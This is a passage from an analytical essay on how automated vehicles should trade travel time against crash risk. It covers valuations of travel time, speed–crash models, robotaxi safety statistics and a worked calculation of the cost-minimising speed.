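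The headline values are uncertain too, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of just under 30 per cent either way. They also depend on who answers the survey. Members of internet panels in Norway gave lower values than other travellers, so researchers there gave their answers less weight. Dekker and colleagues wrote their review to prepare for a new UK study, and they conclude that it is about the right time to run one. They would keep the hypothetical choices but make more use of data from real trips, preferably recorded by GPS.

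### Business, commuting and leisure

Employers pay for the time their employees spend on business trips, so USDOT sets the business VTT equal to pay plus taxes and benefits. This assumes that an hour saved is an hour of extra work. But a train passenger may already be working, and an employee who gets home early may use the time for leisure. A formula David Hensher published in 1977 accounts for both possibilities and for fatigue from travelling, but analysts often lack the data to use it in full.

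In the UK study, researchers instead asked employees what their employers would pay for a faster trip, and checked the answers against interviews with 400 employers. The two groups gave broadly similar values. The average was £18.23 an hour, compared with £28.27 when the researchers used the cost of employing the travellers.

USDOT gives several reasons why personal time is worth less than the cost of employing someone. Part of that cost goes to taxes and benefits rather than take-home pay. Many people work fixed hours and cannot earn more when a journey is shorter. Wages also support family members who earn nothing.

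Commuters, like leisure travellers, travel in their own time, but they usually have to arrive by a set time and fit their travel around a full working day. This makes their time scarcer, which is one reason the UK and Norway value it more highly than leisure travellers' time. USDOT's rate for personal travel includes commuting and does not reflect this difference.

### Unreliable arrival times

A trip that always takes 30 minutes is better than one that takes 20 minutes on some days and 40 on others, even when the average is the same. With the second trip, a traveller has to leave early and waste time on good days, or risk being late on bad ones. The VTT applies only to average journey time, so several countries price reliability separately.

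The usual measure of how much travellers value predictability is the *reliability ratio*, which is the value of removing a minute from the standard deviation of journey time divided by the value of removing a minute from the average. The UK uses 0.4 for car travel. Suppose a driving system waits for larger gaps at junctions, which adds 30 seconds to the average trip and a minute to the standard deviation. At a ratio of 0.4, the extra minute of standard deviation is equivalent to 24 seconds of average travel time, so the total effect is equivalent to a delay of 54 seconds.

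The UK previously used 0.8, based on a 1993 London survey of 354 people, according to the Department for Transport's *Understanding and valuing the impacts of transport investment*. The new figure comes from a much larger sample, but it depends on a debatable choice of denominator. Respondents valued average journey time more highly in the questions about reliability than in the simple questions about time and cost, and Batley and colleagues divided by the higher value. Dividing by the lower one would have given ratios of 0.43 for commuting, 0.64 for business and 0.77 for other trips.

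Drivers may value reliability more than the official figures imply. Dekker and colleagues report that more people pay to use the M6 Toll, a motorway in the English Midlands, than standard values of time would predict, and suggest better reliability as a possible reason. USDOT has not yet issued a standard value for reliability, so the 628,000-hour figure does not include it.

### Whether seconds add up

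A faster driving style saves a little time on each trip. Saving 30 seconds on each of 120 trips adds up to an hour, but it is disputed whether those savings are worth as much as an hour saved all at once. Most appraisals assume that they are. Under this *constant unit value*, 30 seconds is worth about 17 cents at USDOT's $20.10 an hour for local personal travel, and 120 such savings are worth $20.10.

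Critics say that travellers can do little with a saving of 30 seconds and may not even notice it, two objections listed in *Size and sign of time savings* (Bates and Whelan, 2001). The UK survey partly supports these objections, because people put a higher value per hour on larger changes in journey time. To get a single figure, the researchers had to pick one size of change, and they chose 10 minutes, so the official UK value describes savings 20 times as large as 30 seconds. The Department for Transport accepts that such models should be applied only within the range of changes on which they were estimated.

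The main argument for a constant value is consistency. Suppose a government could shorten a journey by 10 minutes with one large scheme or with 20 small ones that save 30 seconds each. If savings of 30 seconds counted for nothing, the 20 schemes would be worthless, even though together they would shorten the journey by the same amount. Allsop (2011) makes this objection in the title of his paper, *Discounting small time savings will favour big schemes*. USDOT adds that there is no persuasive evidence of where the threshold for a worthwhile saving would lie. Australia and New Zealand also treat small and large savings alike, according to Austroads, the association of their road agencies.

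Small savings can also be useful on average even if they are useless to most people. If trains leave every 10 minutes and passengers reach the station at random times, arriving 30 seconds sooner gets one passenger in 20 onto an earlier train, which saves that person 10 minutes. The other 19 gain nothing, but the average saving is still 30 seconds.

The survey evidence against a constant value is also weaker than it looks. Respondents compare each option with a trip they have just made, when the rest of their day is already planned. Over months, they could adjust their plans to a slightly shorter journey. Batley and colleagues concede that the effect of size may come from the survey exercise itself. Dutch researchers tested for this effect in their 2022 national study and found that including it barely changed the VTT. Daly, Tsang and Rohr argue in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-business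 Travel* (2014) that hypothetical choices have shortcomings for valuing small savings, and that there is a strong case for reconsidering the use of data on real behaviour.

For driving software, the better starting point is a constant value per second of travel time, however few seconds are saved. A developer sets a driving style for every trip, so passengers experience it as a lasting change and can plan around it. Small time savings should also be treated the same way as small risks. A single manoeuvre changes the risk of death by perhaps one in a billion, which nobody would notice, and if a developer counted such risks but ignored the seconds, the car would stop altogether.

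The two cases differ somewhat, however, because a billion such risks add up to one expected death, and the person who dies loses everything, while 120 savings of 30 seconds may never give anyone a free hour. Someone persuaded by this difference could value small savings at half the usual rate, for example, which would raise the exchange rate to 1.26 million hours per expected death.

### When nobody has to drive

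A passenger in an automated car can read, work or sleep, and so should lose less from a slow trip than a driver. Making travel time less unpleasant raises Uₜ in DeSerpa's formula, which lowers the VTT. The UK's Department for Transport assumes a 21 per cent reduction in its scenario for a future with more advanced technology. Applying that reduction to USDOT's all-purposes value would lower the value of an hour to about $17.20 and raise the exchange rate to about 795,000 hours per expected death.

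The surveys behind such figures disagree widely. Dekker et al. review studies from Germany (Kolarova et al.), Tokyo (Kato et al.), South Korea (Choi et al.), and Munich (Fu et al.), all based on hypothetical choices.

| Study | Trips | Comparison | Difference in VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolarova and colleagues | Commuting | Automated car against driving | 41% lower |
| Kolarova and colleagues | Leisure and shopping | Automated car against driving | None |
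| Kato and colleagues | Leisure | Automated car against ordinary car | 7% lower, not significant |
| Choi and colleagues | Commuters' trips | Automated car in self-driving against manual mode | 26% lower |
| Fu and colleagues | Trips in Munich | Automated taxi against private car | 18% higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the trip, since the reductions are fairly consistent for work-related travel but not for leisure. The type of vehicle also matters. When Correia and colleagues offered Dutch respondents an automated car with an office interior, the value of travel time was generally lower than in an ordinary car, but a leisure interior made no significant difference. In the Korean survey, respondents valued saving an hour of travel at $13.67 in a shared automated vehicle and $7.61 in a private one, perhaps because people dislike sharing with strangers.

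Respondents also had to imagine the experience. Some surveys describe a private vehicle and others a shared one, and respondents may or may not think about motion sickness. Dekker and colleagues urge particular caution with the Munich figures because the novelty of automated taxis may have influenced the answers.

Japanese guidelines already give passengers in ordinary cars a value of travel time (VTT) about 13.6 per cent below that of drivers. Someone who switches from driving to a robotaxi benefits from no longer having to drive, but someone who switches from an ordinary taxi was already a passenger. A robotaxi company that cut its VTT by 21 per cent for every customer would be assuming that all of them would otherwise have driven.

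Hartwig and colleagues studied more than 13,000 real trips in existing vehicles in Austria and found that VTT can be lower when people do other things on the way. Public transport passengers' VTT was €5.50 an hour when they did nothing else, and €3.95 or €3.35 when they did other things, depending on how much they did. For car drivers, who can do little except listen or talk, VTT was €14.32 without other activities and €14.05 with them, which was not a significant difference. The drivers and passengers were different people on different trips, so the gap between them does not show how VTT would change if a driver became a passenger.

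Molin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same Dutch train travellers to make choices both with and without the equipment for an activity, such as a book. Being able to read lowered the VTT by 31 per cent for commuters and 47 per cent for leisure travellers. This result is hard to reconcile with the automated-car surveys that found no effect on leisure trips, unless people expect reading to be harder in a car. The UK survey, however, found that being able to use travel time had little or no effect on VTT.

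Phones may already have caused some of the fall in the value of travel time (VTT) that people expect from automation. Börjesson, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2021) report in *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time* that surveys in the Netherlands and Sweden, repeated after 13 and 14 years, mostly found a falling VTT among people at the same income level.

A cut of about 20 per cent is reasonable for commuters who would otherwise drive, but the evidence does not support applying it to everyone. Driving style could also change the figure. If a car saves two minutes by braking and cornering harder, passengers may be unable to read or sleep for the rest of the trip, which would raise the cost of each remaining minute. Dekker and colleagues note that very little is known about how a vehicle's motion affects what passengers can do.

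### Empty vehicles

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, on its way to a customer or a depot. No passenger loses time if it goes slowly, and there is no driver to pay. The closest official discussion is about freight, where USDOT mentions the vehicle's operating cost and the interest on the goods it carries as costs of slow travel. USDOT has not issued guidance on how to value either. An empty robotaxi carries no goods, so the main asset tied up is the car itself.

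If a car costs its owner $25,000 a year in interest and lost value and is in use for 5,000 hours a year, its time is worth $5 an hour. At USDOT's VSL, one expected death then equals 2.74 million hours of driving empty, more than four times the figure for a car with an average passenger. An empty car heading for a depot on a clear road should therefore accept much longer delays for the same gain in safety.

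If a customer is waiting, they lose time to the delay as well. The Department for Transport values an hour of waiting for public transport at twice an hour of travel. On that basis, a customer's wait would cost $40.20 an hour at USDOT's rate for local personal trips, and there would be more reason to hurry an empty car to a pick-up than to hurry one with the customer inside. Doubling the value may be too much for someone who can wait at home, and the Munich survey found no significant effect of waiting time for automated taxis.

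Drivers stuck behind an empty car also lose time, and they still have to drive. If three cars follow it with one person in each, the delay costs those three people a total of about $65 an hour at USDOT's average value, which is 13 times the cost of the empty car's time.

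## How speed changes the chance and severity of a crash

To use the exchange rate of 628,000 hours per expected death, a developer has to know how much risk a given change in speed adds. A faster car needs more road to stop, so it hits people and vehicles that a slower car would miss. Its crashes are also more severe, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed.

### Stopping distance

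A car keeps its full speed while the driver or the software reacts, and then it brakes. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Suppose that an attentive person takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and an automated system takes 0.5 seconds, and that both cars slow at 6.5 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
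|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 5.3 m | 17.8 m |
| Human | 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 14.8 m | 35.7 m |
| Automated | 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.3 m | 9.5 m |
| Automated | 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 14.8 m | 21.8 m |

The person driving at 30 km/h stops after 17.8 metres. After the same distance, the person driving at 50 km/h has not yet braked. The automated car stops from 30 km/h after 9.5 metres, but from 50 km/h it is still travelling at about 45 km/h after that distance.

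The automated car's quick reactions do not make up for the extra 20 km/h. Starting from 50 km/h, it is still moving at 26 km/h at the point where the human driver stopped from 30 km/h. It could stop in the same 17.8 metres from 44 km/h. Its developer can keep the speed at 30 km/h for greater safety, raise it to 44 km/h to shorten trips, or choose a speed in between.

A small reduction in speed matters most when a car almost stops in time. In the Santa Monica crash, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Waymo says its car was going under 6 mph when it hit her. With the reaction time and braking rate assumed above, a car going 16 mph instead of 17 when it first detected her at the same distance would have stopped before reaching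 her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, says the car was unoccupied, so going slower would not have delayed any passenger.

### The risk to a pedestrian

Road safety campaigns long quoted a 45 per cent risk of death for a pedestrian hit at 30 mph (48 km/h) and 85 per cent at 40 mph. Those figures came from crash samples that contained too many severe cases. Police and hospitals record almost every death, but they may have no record of a pedestrian who was only bruised. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 km/h and eight of them die. If researchers learn of all eight deaths but only nine of the 92 survivors, they would calculate the risk of death as 8 in 17, or 47 per cent, instead of 8 per cent.

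Rosén and Sander corrected for this in 2009 by weighting German crash records to match national statistics. For an adult hit by the front of a car at v km/h, they estimated the risk of death as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives 1.5 per cent at 30 km/h, 3.6 per cent at 40, 8.3 per cent at 50 and 35 per cent at 70. Tefft's 2013 estimates for the United States are higher, at 10 per cent for 37 km/h and 25 per cent for 51 km/h. They used crashes from the 1990s and also corrected for missing survivors. Tefft also found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph (40 km/h) faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph (56 km/h).

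The correction lowers the whole curve without making it much flatter. On the German figures, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is still more than five times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

### From one car to a whole road

These curves cover only what happens once a pedestrian is in the way. To find the effect of speed on all crashes, researchers compare the number of crashes on a road before and after its average speed changes. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson summarised the relationship in the *power model*:

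crashes after = crashes before × (new speed / old speed)ⁿ

Nilsson reasoned from the laws of physics that the exponent n should be 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes, and 4 for fatal crashes. His 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, tested the model and supported it for injury crashes, fatal crashes and the number of people injured, though not for every outcome. Deaths rise slightly faster with speed than fatal crashes do, because crashes at higher speeds also kill more people per crash.

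Elvik (2009), in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, later used 526 estimates from 115 studies to calculate separate exponents for urban and rural roads. The urban and rural exponents below are from summaries by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, and ONISR (2019), its French counterpart. The 2019 values come from Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*.

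| Version | Outcome | Exponent | 95% interval | Effect of a 10% lower speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fatal crashes | 4 | From theory | 34% fewer |
| Original | Fatal and serious crashes | 3 | From theory | 27% fewer |
| Original | All injury crashes | 2 | From theory | 19% fewer |
| Rural roads | Deaths | 4.6 | 4.0 to 5.2 | 38% fewer |
| Urban roads | Deaths | 3.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 27% fewer |
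| Urban roads | Fatal crashes | 2.6 | – | 24% fewer |
| Urban roads | Injury crashes | 1.2 | – | 12% fewer |
| 2019, roads together | Deaths | 5.5 | 5.3 to 5.7 | 44% fewer |
| 2019, roads together | Injury crashes | 3.9 | 3.8 to 4.1 | 34% fewer |

The evidence is weakest for city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving. The interval estimate for the effect of speed on urban deaths includes zero, so those data cannot rule out that slower traffic makes no difference, although the physics makes that very unlikely.

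The 2019 figures depend on the method used to calculate them. Elvik and colleagues used only studies of changed speed limits or enforcement, because speed humps and similar measures also alter the road itself. This left 18 estimates for deaths, only one of which came from a road where the initial traffic speed was between 50 and 60 km/h. That estimate was 6.5, with a standard error of 3.6. They then joined the averages for each speed band into a single curve and fitted the model to it. A simple weighted average of the same studies gave lower exponents of 4.4 for deaths and 2.4 for injury crashes.

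The power model also implies that slowing from 30 to 20 km/h prevents the same share of deaths as slowing from 90 to 60, since both cut speed by a third. In the main alternative, the *exponential model*, the effect depends on the number of km/h:

crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × (new speed − old speed))

Elvik and colleagues estimated β at 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. With these estimates, the exponential model predicts 55 per cent fewer deaths when speed falls from 30 to 20 km/h and 91 per cent fewer when it falls from 90 to 60 km/h. The power model with an exponent of 5.5 predicts 89 per cent fewer deaths in both cases. The two models fitted the data about equally well, and the choice between them matters mainly at low speeds.

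For small changes in speed, the exponential model behaves like a power model whose exponent is β times the current speed. For deaths, this exponent is 4 at 50 km/h and 2.4 at 30 km/h. Given the value of 4 and the urban estimate of 3.0, an exponent of 3 to 4 is reasonable for a street where traffic travels at 50 km/h, with a wide margin of error.

### Driving slower than the traffic

The models above describe the average speed of all traffic, while a developer controls only its own cars. If other drivers are doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, they may run into the back of a car that obeys the limit or take risks to overtake it. Some people conclude that keeping up with speeding traffic is safer than obeying the limit.

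Some evidence supports this view. In *Speed and road safety*, Elvik (2014) reviewed studies of speed differences and found that a wider spread of speeds goes with more crashes, though researchers cannot yet model the relationship mathematically. But a few very fast drivers may account for most of the spread, in which case slowing down would not cause the crashes.

Researchers can test this by comparing the speeds of cars that crashed with those of other cars on the same roads. Elvik and colleagues reprint the counts from three Australian studies of this kind. The table groups the counts Kloeden and colleagues published in 1997 for roads where most cars travelled at about 60 km/h.

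| Speed | Crashed cars | Comparison cars | Crashed cars per 100 comparison cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 km/h | 10 | 96 | 10 |
| 55 to 60 km/h | 48 | 338 | 14 |
| 65 to 70 km/h | 56 | 161 | 35 |
| 75 km/h or more | 26 | 9 | 289 |

The slow cars crashed slightly less often than those travelling with the traffic, but only ten of the cars that crashed were slow, so the difference could be chance. The rise in risk above 60 km/h is too steep to be chance. The other two studies also show no extra risk for slow cars. Elvik and colleagues accept the criticism that none of the three studies controlled for the kind of person driving, so part of the rise may come from reckless drivers rather than speed. The counts would also leave out a slow car that provoked a crash between two others.

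Data from driverless cars show a similar pattern. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40 per cent less often per mile than into human-driven cars. The estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. It also excludes motorways, where a slow car might face larger speed differences.

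Rear-end crashes are also usually less violent. If a car travelling at 65 km/h hits an equally heavy one travelling at 50, the car in front speeds up by only about 7.5 km/h. But keeping up with traffic does not make a crash with a pedestrian any less severe. The evidence therefore does not support speeding on ordinary streets to match other drivers.

### Whether human curves apply to automated cars

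Speed may matter more for an automated car than for a human driver, because the automated car is more likely to have started braking before it hits anything. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead. A human driver with a 1.5-second reaction time hits her before braking, whether travelling at 50 km/h or 40. An automated car with a half-second reaction time hits her at 36 km/h if it was travelling at 50, but at only 13 km/h if it was travelling at 40. Driving 10 km/h slower therefore lowers the automated car's impact speed by 23 km/h, compared with 10 km/h for the human driver.

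Elvik and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their exponents are higher than older ones. A car with stability control and emergency brake assistance might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, while an older car would crash at either speed. Cars with stability control accounted for 1 per cent of driving in Norway in 1996 and 86 per cent in 2018. The researchers warn against reading much into the few studies that bear on this possibility.

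Automated cars avoid many of the crashes in which a drunk or tired human driver brakes late or not at all. But a perception error also causes late braking or none. If the software does not recognise a pedestrian, the car hits her at full speed despite its half-second reaction time. The short reaction time also helps less when a pedestrian is hidden from view.

Some harm has little to do with how fast a car was travelling, so a curve based on travelling speed would not predict it. In 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

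A safer fleet also has less to gain from slowing down, because the curves give percentage changes, which amount to fewer crashes when the starting rate is low. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. With an exponent of 3, driving 10 per cent faster would add about 7 per billion miles. For a fleet with a fifth of the human rate, it would add 1.5 and save the same amount of time. But the fleet's low rate may depend on cautious speeds, so a developer cannot assume that it would last at higher ones.

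### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The largest set of figures comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares these cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
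| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo cars were involved in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes involving an injury, where human drivers would have had about 169.

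The figures are the company's own, and the human injury rate includes an upward adjustment for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used a different method on about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Across cities, the result ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco it was 35 per cent lower.

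Two independent approaches thus indicate that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easy standard to beat. To compare its cars with a careful driver, Waymo worked with TU Delft, a Dutch university, to develop a computer model of a competent driver (Waymo, 2026). The model is a benchmark for avoiding collisions but not for choosing a speed beforehand.

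Driverless cars also have lower injury rates partly because many have nobody inside to be hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from all US driverless operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. The share was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain the lower rates of airbag deployment, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

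None of these studies shows how much of the improvement comes from speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Teoh study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, but nobody had figures for miles driven at each limit. Separating the effect of speed from those of better perception and constant attention would require crash rates for the same software at different speed settings.

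The figures are even weaker evidence about deaths, which matter most when weighing crash risk against travel time. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate of 22 per billion miles, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none. Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would produce about six, and such a fleet would have about a 6 per cent chance of recording two or fewer. The expected number is probably below six, because Waymo does more of its driving on slow streets. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its simulation results are more favourable. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when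 it replaced the other driver.

There are so few deaths that how researchers count each one makes a large difference. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's usual method counts every crash in which its car makes contact, regardless of fault, so it would include this death.

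### Following distance and gaps at junctions

Following distance is also a trade-off between travel time and safety. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels during its reaction time. At 50 km/h, that is 21 metres for a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds and 7 metres for a system that reacts in half a second. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the one behind manages only 6.5, the gap must be almost 3 metres longer. Developers have turned this reasoning into formal safe-distance rules.

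Following one second further back makes the car arrive only one second later, however long the trip, unless other drivers keep cutting in. On a busy road, longer gaps delay everyone else more because they reduce the number of cars a lane can carry, from 2,400 an hour when cars pass 1.5 seconds apart to 1,800 when they pass 2 seconds apart.

At a junction, the car has to decide how large a gap in the traffic to wait for. If other cars pass at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

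(e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

With 600 cars an hour, waiting for a 7-second gap instead of a 5-second one raises the average wait from 2.8 to 6.3 seconds. With 1,200 cars an hour, the average wait rises from 7.9 to 20.9 seconds. This 13-second increase is about the same as the delay from creeping past the three recreational vehicles, so it is worthwhile only if it brings a similar gain in safety, roughly one death prevented per 180 million turns.

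Driverless cars do especially well at intersections. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, where human drivers would have had about 404. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This may be partly because driverless cars wait longer before turning, but it may also be because they detect oncoming cars better.

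## Calculating the best speed

A driver who speeds up saves time and takes on more risk. With a price on each, there is one speed at which a kilometre of travel costs least. For a car with one person in it, the cost of a kilometre at speed v is

C(v) = VTT/v + VSL × r × (v/v₀)ⁿ

The first term is the cost of travel time, since a kilometre takes 1/v hours. The second is the cost of crash risk, where r is the number of deaths per kilometre at a reference speed v₀, and n is the exponent of the power model.

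At the best speed, v*, the time saved by going slightly faster is worth exactly as much as the added risk costs. Each extra km/h saves VTT/v² and adds n × VSL × r × vⁿ⁻¹/v₀ⁿ. Setting these equal gives

v*ⁿ⁺¹ = VTT × v₀ⁿ / (n × VSL × r)

### A worked example

With the US values of $21.80 an hour and $13.7 million per expected death, an exponent of 4, and 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres at 100 km/h, n × VSL × r is 41.1 cents, v* to the fifth power is 5.3 billion, and v* is about 88 km/h. The death rate is illustrative, but it is close to the 2016 US average, which Geary and Danks give as 1.18 per 100 million miles in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*.

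| Speed | Time, cents per km | Risk, cents per km | Total | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36.33 | 1.33 | 37.66 | 1.0 |
| 80 km/h | 27.25 | 4.21 | 31.46 | 3.1 |
| 88 km/h | 24.77 | 6.16 | 30.93 | 4.5 |
| 100 km/h | 21.80 | 10.28 | 32.08 | 7.5 |
| 110 km/h | 19.82 | 15.04 | 34.86 | 11.0 |

Near the best speed, small changes in speed barely affect the total cost but greatly affect the number of deaths. A developer who chose 80 km/h instead of 88 would raise the total cost by half a cent per kilometre and prevent almost a third of the deaths. Anyone unsure of the inputs therefore has a good reason to choose a speed slightly below the calculated best.

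The exponent makes little difference in this example because the best speed is close to the reference speed. An exponent of 3 gives 92 km/h, and an exponent of 5.5 gives 86 km/h. The VSL matters somewhat more. At $7.3 million, the low end of the range from pooled American studies, the best speed is 100 km/h.

Doubling the VSL to $27.4 million lowers the best speed by only 13 per cent, to 77 km/h, because v* is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the VSL. Deaths per kilometre still fall by 43 per cent, because they are proportional to the fourth power of speed.

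Halving the value of travel time has the same effect on the best speed as doubling the value of a statistical life. If passengers' time is worth 21 per cent less because they can read or work, the best speed falls to 84 km/h and deaths per kilometre fall by 17 per cent. By this calculation, a robotaxi should drive slightly slower than a person whose car is equally safe.

### Why safer cars should drive faster

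Now suppose an automated car has one fifth of a human driver's risk at every speed, roughly in line with the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. Its best speed rises by 38 per cent, from 88 to 122 km/h. At that higher speed, deaths per kilometre fall by only 28 per cent, from 4.5 to 3.3 per billion. They would fall by 80 per cent if the car stayed at 88 km/h.

At the best speed, the cost of time is always n times the cost of risk. If the exponent n is 4, there is one death for every 2.5 million hours of travel (4 × 628,000), however safe the car is. Better technology then reduces deaths only by reducing the time people spend on the road, so it may not prevent most road deaths.

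Going from 88 to 122 km/h causes 2.4 more deaths per billion kilometres and saves 3.1 million hours, which is 1.3 million hours per additional death. Someone who accepts an exchange rate of one death for 628,000 hours therefore has no reason within the calculation to reject the faster speed. They could still object that passengers gain the time while other people bear much of the risk, or that a society should not use up a safety improvement by driving faster.

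The assumption that the risk is one fifth as high at every speed is also doubtful, because Waymo's figures exclude motorways and its low injury rate may depend on driving at cautious speeds.

The same pattern appears with human drivers in Norway. *How can the notion of optimal speed limits best be applied* (Elvik, 2018) reviews 30 years of such calculations and compares estimates for Norwegian roads published in 2002 and 2017.

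| Road | Speed limit | Best limit, 2002 estimate | Best limit, 2017 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Urban arterial | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Rural highway | 80 km/h | 70 km/h | 80 km/h |

Between the two sets of data, injury costs per kilometre fell by 64 per cent on roads with a 50 km/h limit. With an exponent of 4, this fall alone would raise the best speed by 23 per cent. Norway's official value for an hour of car travel also nearly tripled, while its value for preventing a death rose by only 75 per cent.

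Elvik does not recommend 60 km/h on residential streets. By his figures, the change would raise injury costs there from 0.47 to 2.25 kroner per kilometre, and it would conflict with the government's aims of reducing injuries and encouraging walking and cycling. He argues that analysts should help a government meet its objectives rather than tell it to change them. That is a reason a Norwegian analyst might set the result aside, but it is not evidence of an error in the calculation. His better argument is that the calculation omits pedestrians and cyclists who change how they travel because of the traffic.

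### Injuries, energy and passengers

The worked example counts only deaths. Suppose that at 100 km/h the injuries that accompany each death are valued at 1.085 VSLs in total, as in the earlier example of a fleet's crashes. If injuries rise with the square of speed, counting them lowers the best speed from 88 to 77 km/h, a bigger change than a 21 per cent cut in the VTT makes.

Energy has a smaller effect on the best speed. The energy a car uses per kilometre to push through the air rises with the square of its speed. If this costs 1.5 cents per kilometre at 100 km/h, including it lowers the best speed by another 1 km/h, to 76. A petrol car also emits carbon dioxide and local pollutants. Elvik reports that emissions and vehicle operating costs are both lowest at moderate speeds, around 70 km/h for operating costs. On Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit, time, injuries and vehicle operation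 account for nearly all of the total cost, and emissions and noise add very little.

Extra passengers raise the value of the time saved, but they also add to the number of people at risk. If everyone at risk were inside the car, the two effects would cancel out, and a full car should go as fast as one with a single passenger. Suppose that half of the deaths in the worked example are among other road users when the car carries one person. With three people inside, the value of time triples but the total risk only doubles, so the best speed rises from 88 to 96 km/h. An empty car whose time is worth $5 an hour still poses the same risk to other road users, and its best speed is 75 km/h.

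### When the traveller counts only their own risk

A selfish passenger would ignore the half of the risk that falls on other road users. Halving the risk in the formula raises the best speed by 15 per cent, to 101 km/h. At that speed, the passenger gains 0.9 cents per kilometre, other people bear 2.3 cents of extra risk, and total deaths per kilometre rise by 74 per cent.

The gap between the best speed for the passenger and the best speed for society depends on how much of the risk is an external cost. If the share is 10 per cent, the estimate USDOT cites for ordinary cars overall, a selfish passenger would go only 2 per cent too fast. On a street where 90 per cent of the risk falls on people outside the car, the passenger would go 58 per cent too fast, causing about six times as many deaths as at the best speed for society. A developer who sets speeds to please passengers would therefore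 make the largest mistakes on streets with many pedestrians.

Fast traffic also harms people by making them afraid to walk or cycle. Elvik considered a hypothetical kilometre of city street where lowering the limit from 50 to 30 km/h reduces the average speed from 49.5 to 41.3 km/h. He added up ten years of losses to drivers, and of gains to walkers and cyclists from feeling safer and being healthier.

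| Daily traffic | Response of travel to car journey time | Drivers' loss | Walkers' and cyclists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 cars, 450 walkers and cyclists | Average for all trips | 31.6m kroner | 6.8m kroner |
| 9,500 cars, 1,950 walkers and cyclists | Stronger, as for commuting | 31.1m kroner | 80.3m kroner |

The lower limit is worthwhile only in the busier case with the stronger response. With 1,950 walkers and cyclists and the average response, the gain is 29.8 million kroner, just short of the drivers' loss. Much of the gain comes from assuming that walking and cycling become less unpleasant in direct proportion to the fall in car traffic. The example shows that effects on walkers and cyclists can determine whether a lower limit is worthwhile, but finding where they do requires local data.

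### Raising the limit on American freeways

*What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) provides the most thorough test of such a calculation. From 1974, US law limited every highway to 55 mph (89 km/h). In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, but not on other highways, many of which were similar. Van Benthem compared the two groups before and after the change in California, Oregon and Washington. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better cars or more use of seat belts.

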